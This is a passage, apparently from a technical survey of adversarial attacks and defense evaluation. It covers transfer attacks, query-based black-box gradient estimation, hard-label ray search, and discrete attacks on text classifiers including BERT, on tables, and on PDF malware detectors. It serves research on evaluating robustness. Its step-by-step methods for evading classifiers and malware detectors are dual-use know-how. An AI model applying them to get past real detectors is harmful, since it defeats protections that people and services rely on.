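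The exact gradient may not account for the whole drop, since the original test used a different attack. Reported accuracy under DiffAttack, an earlier attack, was already down to 46.88% against the same type of defense. But Du and colleagues argue that some earlier attacks stopped at the first error, which may have been random. When they rechecked DiffAttack's results with new noise, accuracy was 55.49%, and averaging 50 purifications per image raised it to 61.57%. With their own attack, the same averaging lowered accuracy to 42.75%, so that attack's success did not depend on favorable noise.

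The second experiment in *Keep It Real* has the same problem. After 100 PGD iterations against a weaker purifier, worst-case accuracy was 14.1% on 64 images, but the paper notes that the purifier's randomness can also cause errors on images the model normally gets right.

Some newer purifiers run their own optimisation, which makes them even harder to differentiate. If one step is u = x − η∇E(x), its derivative is I − ηH, where H contains the second derivatives of E. *TARO* (2026) points out that treating ∇E as a constant drops the ηH term, so the attack no longer has the defence's true gradient. The attack may then waste its perturbation budget on changes that the purifier will undo.

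Recent papers still include weak tests. *NADD* (2026) uses the adjoint method where it can't compute full gradients, although it acknowledges that the result is inexact. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests two purifiers for the web pages that AI agents read, and it differentiates through every denoising step. Accuracy was still 30% with one purifier and 35% with the other at a budget of 128/255, which is enough to turn a whole page grey. The test used only ten pages, but unless the agent could guess correctly that often, the attack must have missed perturbations that work.

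### Does reinforcement learning make a classifier robust?

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) claims that training a classifier with reinforcement learning protects it against gradient attacks. During training, the classifier samples a class from its output probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. Half the time it picks uniformly instead, to encourage exploration. The table shows accuracy (%) for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10.

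| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary + adversarial training | Reinforcement learning + adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2, ε = 7 | 5.00 | 55.77 | 4.96 | 48.63 |
| PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 13.35 | 15.76 | 25.08 | 38.49 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.42 | 16.71 | 24.87 | 36.27 |
| Examples made on the ordinary model | 5.81 | 8.29 | 9.53 | 30.88 |

The main result is the rise in accuracy from 5% to 56% in the first row. But examples made on the ordinary model reduce the second model's accuracy to 8.29%, so a black-box attack lowers it 47 points further than the white-box attack does. Zou and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning hides adversarial examples without removing them, although they consider this a practical benefit.

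Their own figures also show that the ℓ2 attack was weak. A CIFAR-10 perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel has an ℓ2 length of at most 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, so every perturbation in the ℓ∞ test at 8/255 fits within an ℓ2 budget of 2. The ℓ∞ attack reduced accuracy to 15.76%, so the model's accuracy at that ℓ2 budget can be no higher, but the ℓ2 attack reduced it only to 69.05%. Similarly, the ℓ∞ result at 16/255 shows that accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.18%, but the ℓ2 attack gave 65.52%.

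The weakness also appeared outside reinforcement learning. An ordinary ResNet-18, a deeper network, kept 46.08% accuracy at ε = 7, although Rony and colleagues' attack had fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 model on almost every image at ε = 0.5.

Zou and colleagues attribute the protection to small gradients that keep changing direction. Small gradients alone shouldn't weaken their ℓ2 attack, because it normalises each step. The cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the ordinary model and −0.2 for the protected one. Steps that are too long can also make gradients change direction, as they did for PGD in the one-input example. Rerunning the attack with shorter steps would be an easy way to check for this.

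The training loss is −log p_y when the sampled class is correct and zero otherwise. This is ordinary cross-entropy on a random subset of the images, weighted towards those the model already gets right.

With adversarial training, the reinforcement-learning models keep their advantage against transferred examples and the stronger gradient attacks, which masking alone can't explain. But they trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the ordinary models for 100, so the gain may come from longer training. On CIFAR-100 the advantage nearly disappeared, and under APGD with cross-entropy the ordinary adversarially trained model was slightly ahead, at 19.02% to 17.95%.

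## Perturbing a model whose gradients are out of reach

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs cannot compute its gradient directly. Someone evaluating a model with masked gradients faces much the same problem. The attacker can instead compute the gradient on a different model and hope that the perturbation transfers to the target, or estimate the gradient from the target's outputs.

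### Errors that different models share

Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of six MNIST models and tested the other five on them. The table shows the error rate (%), with the model that produced the examples on the left and the model tested on them along the top. The last column gives the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel.

| Made on | Linear, light penalty | Linear, medium | Linear, heavy | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder features | Distortion |
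|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.10 |
| Linear, heavy | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100-unit network | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 0.058 |
| 200-unit network | 38.2 | 14.0 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features | 23.4 | 16.0 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
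| Random noise | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

Some of these figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they look. The heavily penalised linear model already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, so most of its column shows almost no transfer. Examples made on that model fooled the others most often, but they were also the most distorted. The 100-unit network gives clearer evidence, because it made no errors on the unaltered or noisy images but misclassified 20.3% of the examples made on the 200-unit network.

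A second experiment used networks trained on separate halves of the data. Adversarial examples made on one network caused an error rate of only 5.9% on a network of the same shape trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for noise. Enlarging the same perturbations from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of that size raised it only to 2.7%. The perturbations' direction was useful on both networks, but the smallest step that fooled the first network was usually too small to fool the second.

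### Why a borrowed gradient works

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer with the linearised loss. Let g_S be the source model's input gradient and g_T the target's. The best ℓ2 step on the source is ε·g_S/‖g_S‖2, and it raises the target's loss by about

ε · (g_S · g_T)/‖g_S‖2 = ε‖g_T‖2 · cos(g_S, g_T)

With the target's own gradient, the gain would be ε‖g_T‖2. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box gain that survives the transfer.

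Separately trained models may agree because they learn the same labels from similar images and so tend to pick up the same predictive features, including fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment supports this, because a new network learned to classify ordinary images by training on another network's perturbations.

On large networks, however, the agreement is weak. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five ImageNet classifiers and found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between their gradients, which they describe as almost orthogonal. But an ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528 = 0.0026. A cosine of 0.02 is about eight times larger, though it preserves only 2% of the white-box gain.

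One step along the gradient of a different network still caused the other networks to misclassify 75% to 93% of images, compared with 14% to 33% for random noise of the same size. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 intensity levels out of 255, and over such distances the gradient at the original image poorly predicts how the loss changes. Liu and colleagues plotted the networks' decision boundaries around one photograph and found that they aligned well. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured this more systematically and found that two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the data.

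Close boundaries can't fully explain transfer, because it is often asymmetric, as *TREND* (2020) notes in its review of earlier work. The formula allows for this asymmetry. The cosine is the same in both directions, but the gain also depends on the size of the target's gradient, so a steeper model is easier to fool.

### Perturbations that overfit their source

An attack that works better on the source model can transfer worse to the target. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) notes this about iterative FGSM, which beats the one-step version on the source model but transfers less well. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the source's loss that the target doesn't share.

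Demontis and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer from a source model to a target model by training classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Sources and targets learned from different images, and each type of model had a strongly and a weakly regularised version. The strongly regularised models made better sources on average, even with a fifth of the training data. A weakly regularised model's loss changes more when its training set changes, so an attack is more likely to stop at a peak in the loss that other models don't share. The largest model had only two hidden layers of 50 units, so the result may not carry over to modern image classifiers.

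Liu and colleagues saw something similar in a large network. Perturbations averaging 1.2 to 1.6 intensity levels always fooled the network they were computed on, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. In the plot for one photograph, VGG-16 had a small hole of misclassified points inside the region for the correct label that no other network had. An attack that stops in such a hole has found an error that only one model makes.

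### Momentum, altered inputs and several sources

To transfer better, an attacker can average gradients in a way that cancels what is peculiar to one point or one model. Momentum averages over the steps of the attack. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced the version that most transfer attacks build on:

m becomes μm + g/‖g‖1

x + δ becomes clip(x + δ + α · sign(m))

Suppose μ = 1 and the first two normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, −0.3). A plain iterative attack raises the second input at the first step and lowers it at the second. With momentum, the attack follows the sum of the two gradients, m = (1.3, 0.1), so it raises both inputs again. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), adding iterations made the plain attack transfer less well, while the momentum attack's success levelled off.

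Before computing each gradient, the attacker can randomly transform the image, for example by resizing and padding it, dimming it or blending in a little of another picture. The attack then averages over versions of the image, much as attacks on randomised defenses do, though here the target need not be random. Gradients from the altered copies do little to reinforce a perturbation that works only at one exact alignment with the source model's filters.

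Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. They made examples on ResNet-34 with ε = 8/255 and ten steps. The table shows the percentage of examples that fooled Inception-v3 and Swin-T, a vision transformer.

| Input transformation | Inception-v3, plain | Inception-v3, momentum | Swin-T, plain | Swin-T, momentum |
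|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 36.8 | 13.5 | 26.0 |
| Shifting | 23.4 | 34.1 | 16.8 | 23.5 |
| Dimming | 29.6 | 52.6 | 18.8 | 33.4 |
| Resizing and padding | 35.6 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 35.9 |
| Blending in other images | 37.9 | 63.0 | 25.1 | 40.6 |

Momentum helped in every row, and most of the transformations helped further, though shifting made the momentum attack slightly worse. In *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021), the attacker averages the attack directions found at points around the input. The best version of this attack fooled three adversarially trained models 94.6% of the time on average.

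The third option is to attack several source models at once. For a targeted attack, Liu and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy of the models' average probability for the target label:

−log Σ_k a_k p_t^(k)

Here p_t^(k) is model k's probability for the target label, and the weights a_k add up to 1. If n gradients are equally long and mutually orthogonal, and each has a cosine of c with the target model's gradient, their average has a cosine of c√n. Four sources would raise the cosine from 0.02 to 0.04.

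With four sources, untargeted examples fooled the fifth network on at least 94% of images, with smaller perturbations than in the single-source attacks. The improvement was more striking for targeted attacks. The chosen label transferred at most 4% of the time from one source, but 11% to 46% of the time from four sources to the held-out network, although these perturbations were larger. The average over the source networks can be high without every one of them being fooled, and they gave the target label on only 63% to 99% of the examples.

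Liu and colleagues also sent targeted examples to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. Of the examples made on four networks, 76% got labels irrelevant to the picture, and 18% got a label close to the target. For examples made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the labels themselves because the service used different categories from ImageNet.

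An attacker without a suitable source can train one. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work by Papernot and others, who synthesised inputs, had the target label them, and trained a substitute on the answers. (AdvGAN, a generator-based attack, also has a black-box version that uses a substitute.)

### Adaptive scaling

Tao and colleagues' own contribution, from December 2025, concerns the sign function. It moves every pixel by the same amount, even if the pixel's momentum is close to zero and about to change direction. Their method, AdaMI, divides each pixel's momentum by its recent typical size:

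v becomes βv + (1 − β)m²

step = α_t · m/√v

If a pixel's momentum has typically been about 1 and is now 0.1, the pixel moves by a tenth of α_t. With β = 0, m/√v equals the sign of m.

AdaMI raised the success rate from 36.8% to 38.4% on Inception-v3 and from 26.0% to 28.0% on Swin-T. Applying the same scaling to NCS, a much stronger recent attack, raised its success rate from 62.8% to 64.5% on Inception-v3 and from 49.5% to 52.2% on Swin-T. These gains are consistent but small compared with those from momentum itself. The experimenters also chose β partly by how well the attacks transferred. Even without the scaling, NCS took about 14 times as long as the basic momentum attack.

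The paper's proof that AdaMI converges assumes that the loss is concave within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on real networks dips between maxima, which a concave loss can't do. The claim that AdaMI's perturbations are less perceptible is also doubtful, because AdaMI scored worse than the momentum attack (34.6 against 30.3) on FID, which measures how far the altered images' statistics are from the originals'.

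### One perturbation for many inputs

An attacker can also average over inputs. A universal perturbation is a single δ that causes errors on many of them:

maximise (1/N) Σ_i L(x_i + δ, y_i) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

To compute a shared perturbation δ with PGD, the attacker only needs to average the input gradients at all the points x_i + δ at each step, move δ along the average and project it back into the budget. The finished perturbation works on new images without further gradients or queries.

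In the toy model, δ = (−0.15, 0.15) lowers the margin of A over B by 0.6 for every input. The model then misclassifies as B every input of class A whose margin was less than 0.6, but inputs of class B move further from the boundary. This matters less with many classes, because if a perturbation pushed every image towards one label, that label would be wrong for nearly all of them.

Liu and colleagues report that Moosavi-Dezfooli and others found universal perturbations for ImageNet networks, and that these also transferred between networks in untargeted attacks. Liu and colleagues computed their own perturbations separately for each image on VGG-16. Like the universal perturbations, these shifted predictions towards a few labels to some extent. Depending on the network, between 7% and 15% of the images were classified as "jigsaw puzzle".

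### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can measure its gradient directly. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For a small h,

L(x + h·e_i) ≈ L(x) + h·g_i + ½h²H_ii

L(x − h·e_i) ≈ L(x) − h·g_i + ½h²H_ii

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the curvature term and leaves the finite-difference estimate:

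g_i ≈ [L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)]/(2h)

In the toy model with h = 0.01, the losses at (0.61, 0.4) and (0.59, 0.4) are 0.5679 and 0.5867. The estimate is −0.0188/0.02 = −0.94, which matches the exact gradient.

Estimating a gradient this way takes two queries per coordinate, so one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs takes 6,144 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would take 122,880 queries. A single gradient for an ImageNet input takes 301,056.

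The attacker can save queries by measuring the slope along a few random directions instead. Let u_1 to u_q be random directions of length 1 in d dimensions. Two queries give the slope g·u_i along each one, and the estimate is

ĝ = (d/q) Σ_i (g·u_i) u_i

A random direction captures 1/d of the gradient on average, which is why the formula multiplies by d. The estimate is right on average, but its variance is large. For independent directions, the expected squared error is

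E‖ĝ − g‖2² = ((d − 1)/q) ‖g‖2²

With d = 3,072 and q = 50, the error is typically about eight times as long as the gradient itself. The estimate is still useful to an attack that normalises its steps, because that attack needs only the direction. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/d) = 0.13, so the attacker gets 13% of the best possible ℓ2 gain for 100 queries. This is about eight times as much gain per query as the full finite-difference estimate gives.

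### Finding a direction from labels alone

If the target returns only its top label, these differences are nearly always zero, because a tiny change to the input rarely alters the label. Label-only attacks therefore collect their information at the decision boundary, where the label does change.

One family of attacks, which includes HopSkipJumpAttack, starts with an image the model misclassifies, such as a heavily altered copy of the original. The attack searches along the line to the original until it reaches the boundary where the label becomes correct, then tries small random changes there. Adding up the changes that keep the wrong label and subtracting those that restore the right one gives a direction roughly perpendicular to the boundary. The attack moves in that direction, then searches back towards the original for a closer boundary point.

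Ray-search attacks look instead for the direction r with the shortest distance D(r) from the original image to an error. A binary search finds this distance, and ten queries narrow the range by a factor of 1,024. D varies smoothly even though the label doesn't, so the attacker can estimate its gradient. Running a binary search for every random direction would take many queries, so the attacker turns r slightly, moves the old distance D(r) in the new direction and checks the label with a single query. A wrong label means the boundary is closer in that direction.

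In the toy model, lowering only x1 reaches the boundary after a distance of 0.2, at (0.4, 0.4). Moving the same distance in the direction (−1, 0.1) instead of (−1, 0) leads to about (0.401, 0.420), which the model labels B, so raising x2 helps cross the boundary.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculated how accurate such estimates are. With q orthogonal random directions, the expected cosine with the true gradient of D is about √(2q/(πd)), or 0.10 for q = 50 and d = 3,072. Using only the signs of the slopes gives about 80% of the cosine that their exact values would give.

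Their attack, Prior-OPT, adds a borrowed gradient. It works as follows:

1. Follow the current ray to the boundary of a source model and compute the source's gradient there. Call this direction p.
2. Draw random directions at right angles to p and combine them into one direction, using one query each for the signs.
3. Measure by binary search how much D changes along p and along the combined direction.
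4. Add the two directions, weighted by those changes, and turn the ray against the result.

The third step protects the attacker from a poor source by giving p little weight when moving along it hardly changes the distance. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, a borrowed direction with a cosine of 0.3 raises the typical accuracy in the example above from 0.10 to 0.32, while one with a cosine of 0.02 barely changes it.

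The table shows the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation on 1,000 ImageNet images after different numbers of queries. The rows without a source are for Sign-OPT, the older method that uses only signs.

| Target and sources | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, no source | 37.2 | 21.2 | 8.98 | 4.75 |
| ResNet-101, one source | 18.4 | 7.10 | 2.84 | 2.16 |
| ResNet-101, five sources | 15.6 | 5.40 | 1.88 | 1.61 |
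| Vision transformer, no source | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.56 | 4.57 |
| Vision transformer, ResNet-50 as source | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.85 | 5.20 |
| Vision transformer, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.93 | 3.61 |

The gain is large when the source models are well matched to the target. With ResNet-50 as the only source and the vision transformer as the target, the attack did slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 5,000 queries, so Ma and colleagues' claim to outperform every earlier method doesn't hold for all sources. Adding ConViT, which is also a transformer, as a source fixed this shortfall.

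### Search without a gradient

Square Attack uses the target model's scores without estimating a gradient. At each step it picks a random square in the image and changes each colour channel there by the full +ε or −ε. It keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. Each trial takes one query, however many pixels the square covers.

Finite differences with a tiny h are as misleading as a masked gradient, because they measure the slope of the same flat or jagged surface. Square Attack makes longer jumps, which can cross a plateau. In the version of the toy model that rounds its inputs, the adversarial point (0.44, 0.56) is one of the four corners of the allowed square, so trying corners at random would soon find it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, on which Square Attack outperformed APGD, has the same kind of plateaus.

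### What a failed transfer attack shows

A transferred adversarial example that succeeds is as good as any other, because the target misclassifies it, but a failed transfer is weak evidence that the target is robust. Tao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ResNet-34, where it succeeded 99.6% of the time. The resulting images fooled Inception-v3 only 20.7% of the time and a small vision transformer 8.7% of the time. A test based on this attack alone would have given Inception-v3 about 79% robust accuracy. Yet a multi-step attack by Kurakin and colleagues that used Inception-v3's own gradients fooled it more than 99% of the time.

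The failure shows that this source, attack and budget were not enough for an attacker who can't query the target. Even that conclusion is fragile, since momentum and blended inputs tripled the success rate on Inception-v3 with the same source and budget. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* suggests defending an ensemble by making its members' decision boundaries less similar to those of the attacker's source model. This could make the source model's gradients less useful to the attacker without moving the nearest adversarial example further from the original input.

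## Text, files and tables, whose values cannot change continuously

A gradient gives an attacker the direction in which to change an input, but many inputs can't be changed by a small amount in that direction. There is no word a tenth of the way from "good" to "great", a file can't contain 0.3 of an embedded script, and a column for marital status holds one of a few categories. Images mostly avoid this problem because a pixel has 256 closely spaced levels. With text, files and tables, the attacker has to find an allowed change that roughly follows the gradient, then check that it works.

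### Adding keywords to a PDF file

Biggio and colleagues dealt with this in their 2013 attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords, which name types of embedded objects, occurred in a file. A classifier used these counts, x, to compute a score s(x), which was positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones.

The attack minimises s(x) while keeping x within a distance d_max of the original. It works like PGD, including the projection step, and runs until the objective stops improving. It continues past the decision boundary because the defender could catch a file that barely passes by adjusting the threshold slightly.

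Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy. Biggio and colleagues therefore let keyword counts rise but never fall, and d_max became the maximum number of keywords the attacker could add. For features that take only certain values, they suggest moving to a nearby allowed point that improves the objective, choosing the one whose change from the current point best matches the gradient's direction.

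Suppose a linear detector gives a file a score of 1.5. Each added copy of keyword A lowers the score by 0.4, and each added copy of B lowers it by 0.1. Removing a copy of C would lower it the most, by 0.6, but the rule forbids it. The attacker adds A instead, and the fourth copy brings the score to −0.1.

Biggio and colleagues also added a term that rewards similarity to legitimate files:

F(x) = s(x) − (λ/n) Σ_i k((x − x_i)/h)

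Here the x_i are n legitimate files, and k is a function that is large when x is close to x_i. The constant h sets how quickly k falls with distance, and λ sets the weight of the term. Training does little to determine the score where there is no data, so a search that follows only the score can end there, at a point where the score is flat and the model still classifies the file as malicious. An attacker using a substitute model has another reason to stay near real data, because the substitute is least reliable far from it.

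"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" first showed the effect of the density term on handwritten digits, by making a linear SVM mistake a 3 for a 7. Without the term, the altered image fooled the model but hardly resembled a 7. Adding it made the score fall more slowly and turned the image into a visible mixture of the two digits.

The PDF experiment used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, half for training and half for testing, with each detector set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files. An attacker with full knowledge and no density term almost always got past the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword until its count reached the cap of 100, then moved on to the next.

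Neural networks seemed much more robust only because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the search couldn't start for many files. This is an early case of gradient masking. The density term gave the search a direction, and the networks then missed many more of the altered files. Against the linear SVM, whose scores had no flat regions, the term weakened the attack by making its path less direct.

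In the limited-knowledge test, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but had to train a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target. Without the density term, this attacker succeeded only slightly less often than one with full knowledge.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Text is harder to perturb than keyword counts because its units have no natural order. A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which may be characters, words or parts of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The loss has a gradient with respect to these embeddings, but only certain vectors correspond to tokens.

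Let e_a be the embedding of the token at some position, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Replacing token a with token b changes the embedding by e_b − e_a, so the linearised loss predicts

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a)·g

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this estimate in a slightly different form. It represents a token as a one-hot vector t, with a 1 for the token present and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The embedding is then Σ_j t_j e_j, so, by the chain rule, ∂L/∂t_j = e_j·g. Replacing token a with token b lowers t_a from 1 to 0 and raises t_b from 0 to 1, so the predicted change is ∂L/∂t_b − ∂L/∂t_a, which is the same quantity.

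One forward and one backward pass are enough to rank every possible character swap. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, measuring the loss for each swap directly would take 200 × 69 = 13,800 forward passes.

But the ranking can be wrong because a swap moves the embedding a long way in one step. Suppose e_a = (1, 1), g = (0.5, 0.2), and changing the embedding by (d1, d2) changes the loss by 0.5d1 + 0.2d2 − 0.2d1². The estimate leaves out the last term.

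| Replacement | Embedding | Change in embedding | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | (4, 1) | (3, 0) | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| c | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| d | (0, 3) | (−1, 2) | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The estimate ranks b first, but swapping in b lowers the loss, and c is the best swap. An image attack could take a short step towards b and compute a new gradient there, but a text attack cannot, because no token exists at that point. The attacker should therefore use the estimate to shortlist candidates, then run each one through the model.

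HotFlip uses a beam search to change several characters. At each step, it keeps the most promising altered texts, computes a new gradient for each, and adds up the predicted gains. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps because either one shifts the rest of the word.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters and rejected any that produced another word in the vocabulary. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to move the prediction from world news to science and technology. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

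They also trained classifiers on several kinds of altered text and attacked them with character swaps.

| Training | Error on unaltered text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With adversarial noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Adding adversarial noise to the embeddings helped less than real swaps, probably because the noise produces vectors that don't match any text. The best model still failed on most texts, partly because training used a weaker version of the attack that chose all its swaps from a single gradient.

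Swapping whole words is more likely to change the meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier ought to change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the original word and its replacement to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. This low rate reflects the strictness of the rules as much as the robustness of the model.

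### Mixing tokens and returning to real ones

Another approach lets each position hold a mixture of tokens during the attack. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) give each position a probability distribution π over the vocabulary and feed the model the mixed embedding Σ_j π_j e_j. The probabilities come from a softmax over adjustable numbers, so gradient descent can optimise them.

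The attacker must eventually choose real tokens, and this can undo the increase in loss. In the example above, an equal mixture of a and b has the embedding (2.5, 1), which raises the loss by 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.3. But choosing b lowers the loss by 0.3, and choosing a leaves the text unchanged.

Guo and colleagues reduce this error with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the adjustable numbers and divides them by a temperature before the softmax. At low temperatures each sample is close to a single token, so the attack optimises over inputs that resemble real text. Afterwards it samples up to 100 real texts from the distribution and tries them on the model one at a time until one succeeds. The attack reduced the accuracy of a news classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5%.

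Converting tokens to text can cause another error. The attack might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", but the model's tokeniser would split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made an attack fail. They computed their results after tokenising the text again.

To preserve meaning, the attack penalises text that has low probability under a language model or a low similarity score with the original. This doesn't always work. In one example published as a success, the target model had to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The attack changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. The edit reversed the meaning of the sentence, so the new answer is arguably correct.

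MANGO, the attack in Gaiński and Bałazy's *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (2023), converts token distributions back to real tokens one position at a time. It starts with the position where the distribution is most spread out, shortlists tokens by probability and gradient direction, and computes the actual loss for each. It locks in the best token, then optimises the remaining positions again to offset any weakening of the attack.

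They compared this with choosing all the tokens at once, with Guo and colleagues' method (GBDA) and with three attacks that use no gradients. The table shows the accuracy (%) of BERT classifiers on 1,000 training texts per task.

| Task | All at once | GBDA | One at a time | Best attack without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43.7 | 12.9 | 2.7 | 12.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 30.5 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
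| Yelp reviews | 35.1 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Inference, first sentence altered | 31.6 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Inference, second sentence altered | 8.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

Choosing all the tokens at once was by far the worst way to use the gradient, even though it had reached the lowest adversarial loss before rounding on a sample of film reviews. An attack without gradients gave the best result on both sets of reviews and, by one similarity measure, also kept the text closer to the original. Gradients are useful for text, but their advantage over trial and error is much smaller than for images.

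Researchers also use related token-gradient searches to test the safety training of large language models.

### Columns that depend on each other

Tables also have rules about which values can occur together. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers describing 61 attacks on models for data such as loan applications and network records, and sorts these rules into three kinds.

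| Rule | Example | Usual treatment | Papers that apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some columns can't change | Date of birth | Leave them out of the step | 33 |
| Each column has its own valid values | Age is a whole number from 0 to 120 | Clip, round or project | 38 |
| Columns depend on each other | Total debt is mortgage debt plus card debt | Projection, a penalty or a constraint solver | 28 |

Only 13 papers apply all three. The last kind of rule is the hardest, because correcting a row after the attack can reverse the attack's effect. Suppose that raising card debt by one unit raises the loss by 0.3, and raising total debt by one unit lowers it by 0.5. An attack that treats the columns separately raises card debt and lowers total debt, for a predicted increase in loss of 0.8. But total debt must rise with card debt, so the corrected row changes the loss by 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Lowering both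 by one unit would have raised the loss by 0.2.

The remedy is to compute the total from its parts before differentiating, so that the chain rule includes both effects. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a similar attack on industrial control systems, ConAML, which follows the gradient for the independent variables and adjusts the dependent ones to match. Other attacks add a penalty to the loss for broken rules, or use a logic solver to find a valid row near the altered one. If the list of rules is incomplete, the solver can still return impossible rows.

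Norms also measure change in a table poorly. Switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one column, but it gives a bank good reason to reconsider the loan. Even so, 34 of the 53 papers use an ℓp norm in the attack's objective, and only six explicitly consider whether the true label stays the same.

According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, one of the reviewed papers rejects that last requirement, arguing that an attack is a threat whenever the altered row is feasible and the attacker gets the result they want. This argument is reasonable for fraud, where the attacker's profit matters more than the size of the change. But if the row's true label has also changed, the result no longer shows that the model made a mistake.

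### From a feature vector back to a file

Software detectors usually classify a list of features extracted from a program, so a gradient attack produces an altered list instead of an altered program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the problem of turning that list back into a program. Let φ be the function that extracts the features x = φ(z) from a program z. This function usually has no inverse and no derivative, so the attacker can't compute a program that has the altered features x + δ, and such a program may not exist.

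Changing a real program also changes features the attacker didn't choose. A new function call, for example, needs valid arguments and may need extra libraries, and these add features of their own. The altered program z′ therefore has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where η contains the side effects. They don't follow the gradient, so they may help or hurt the attack. If δ lowers a detector's score from 1.5 to −0.5 and the side effects add 0.7, the score ends at 0.2 and the detector still flags the program. This is another reason for an attacker to go well past the boundary.

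Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack on the features is necessary for a successful attack on the real object, provided the limits on the features follow from those on the object. It is sufficient only if the attacker can make every allowed feature change in a real object. Image attacks meet this condition because the attacker can set each pixel independently. Biggio and colleagues argue that their keyword counts come close, since inserting a comment raises the comment count, but they accept that more complex features are hard to turn back into files.

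The altered object must also still do what the attacker needs. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticizes existing work for not checking whether the altered network traffic remains malicious.

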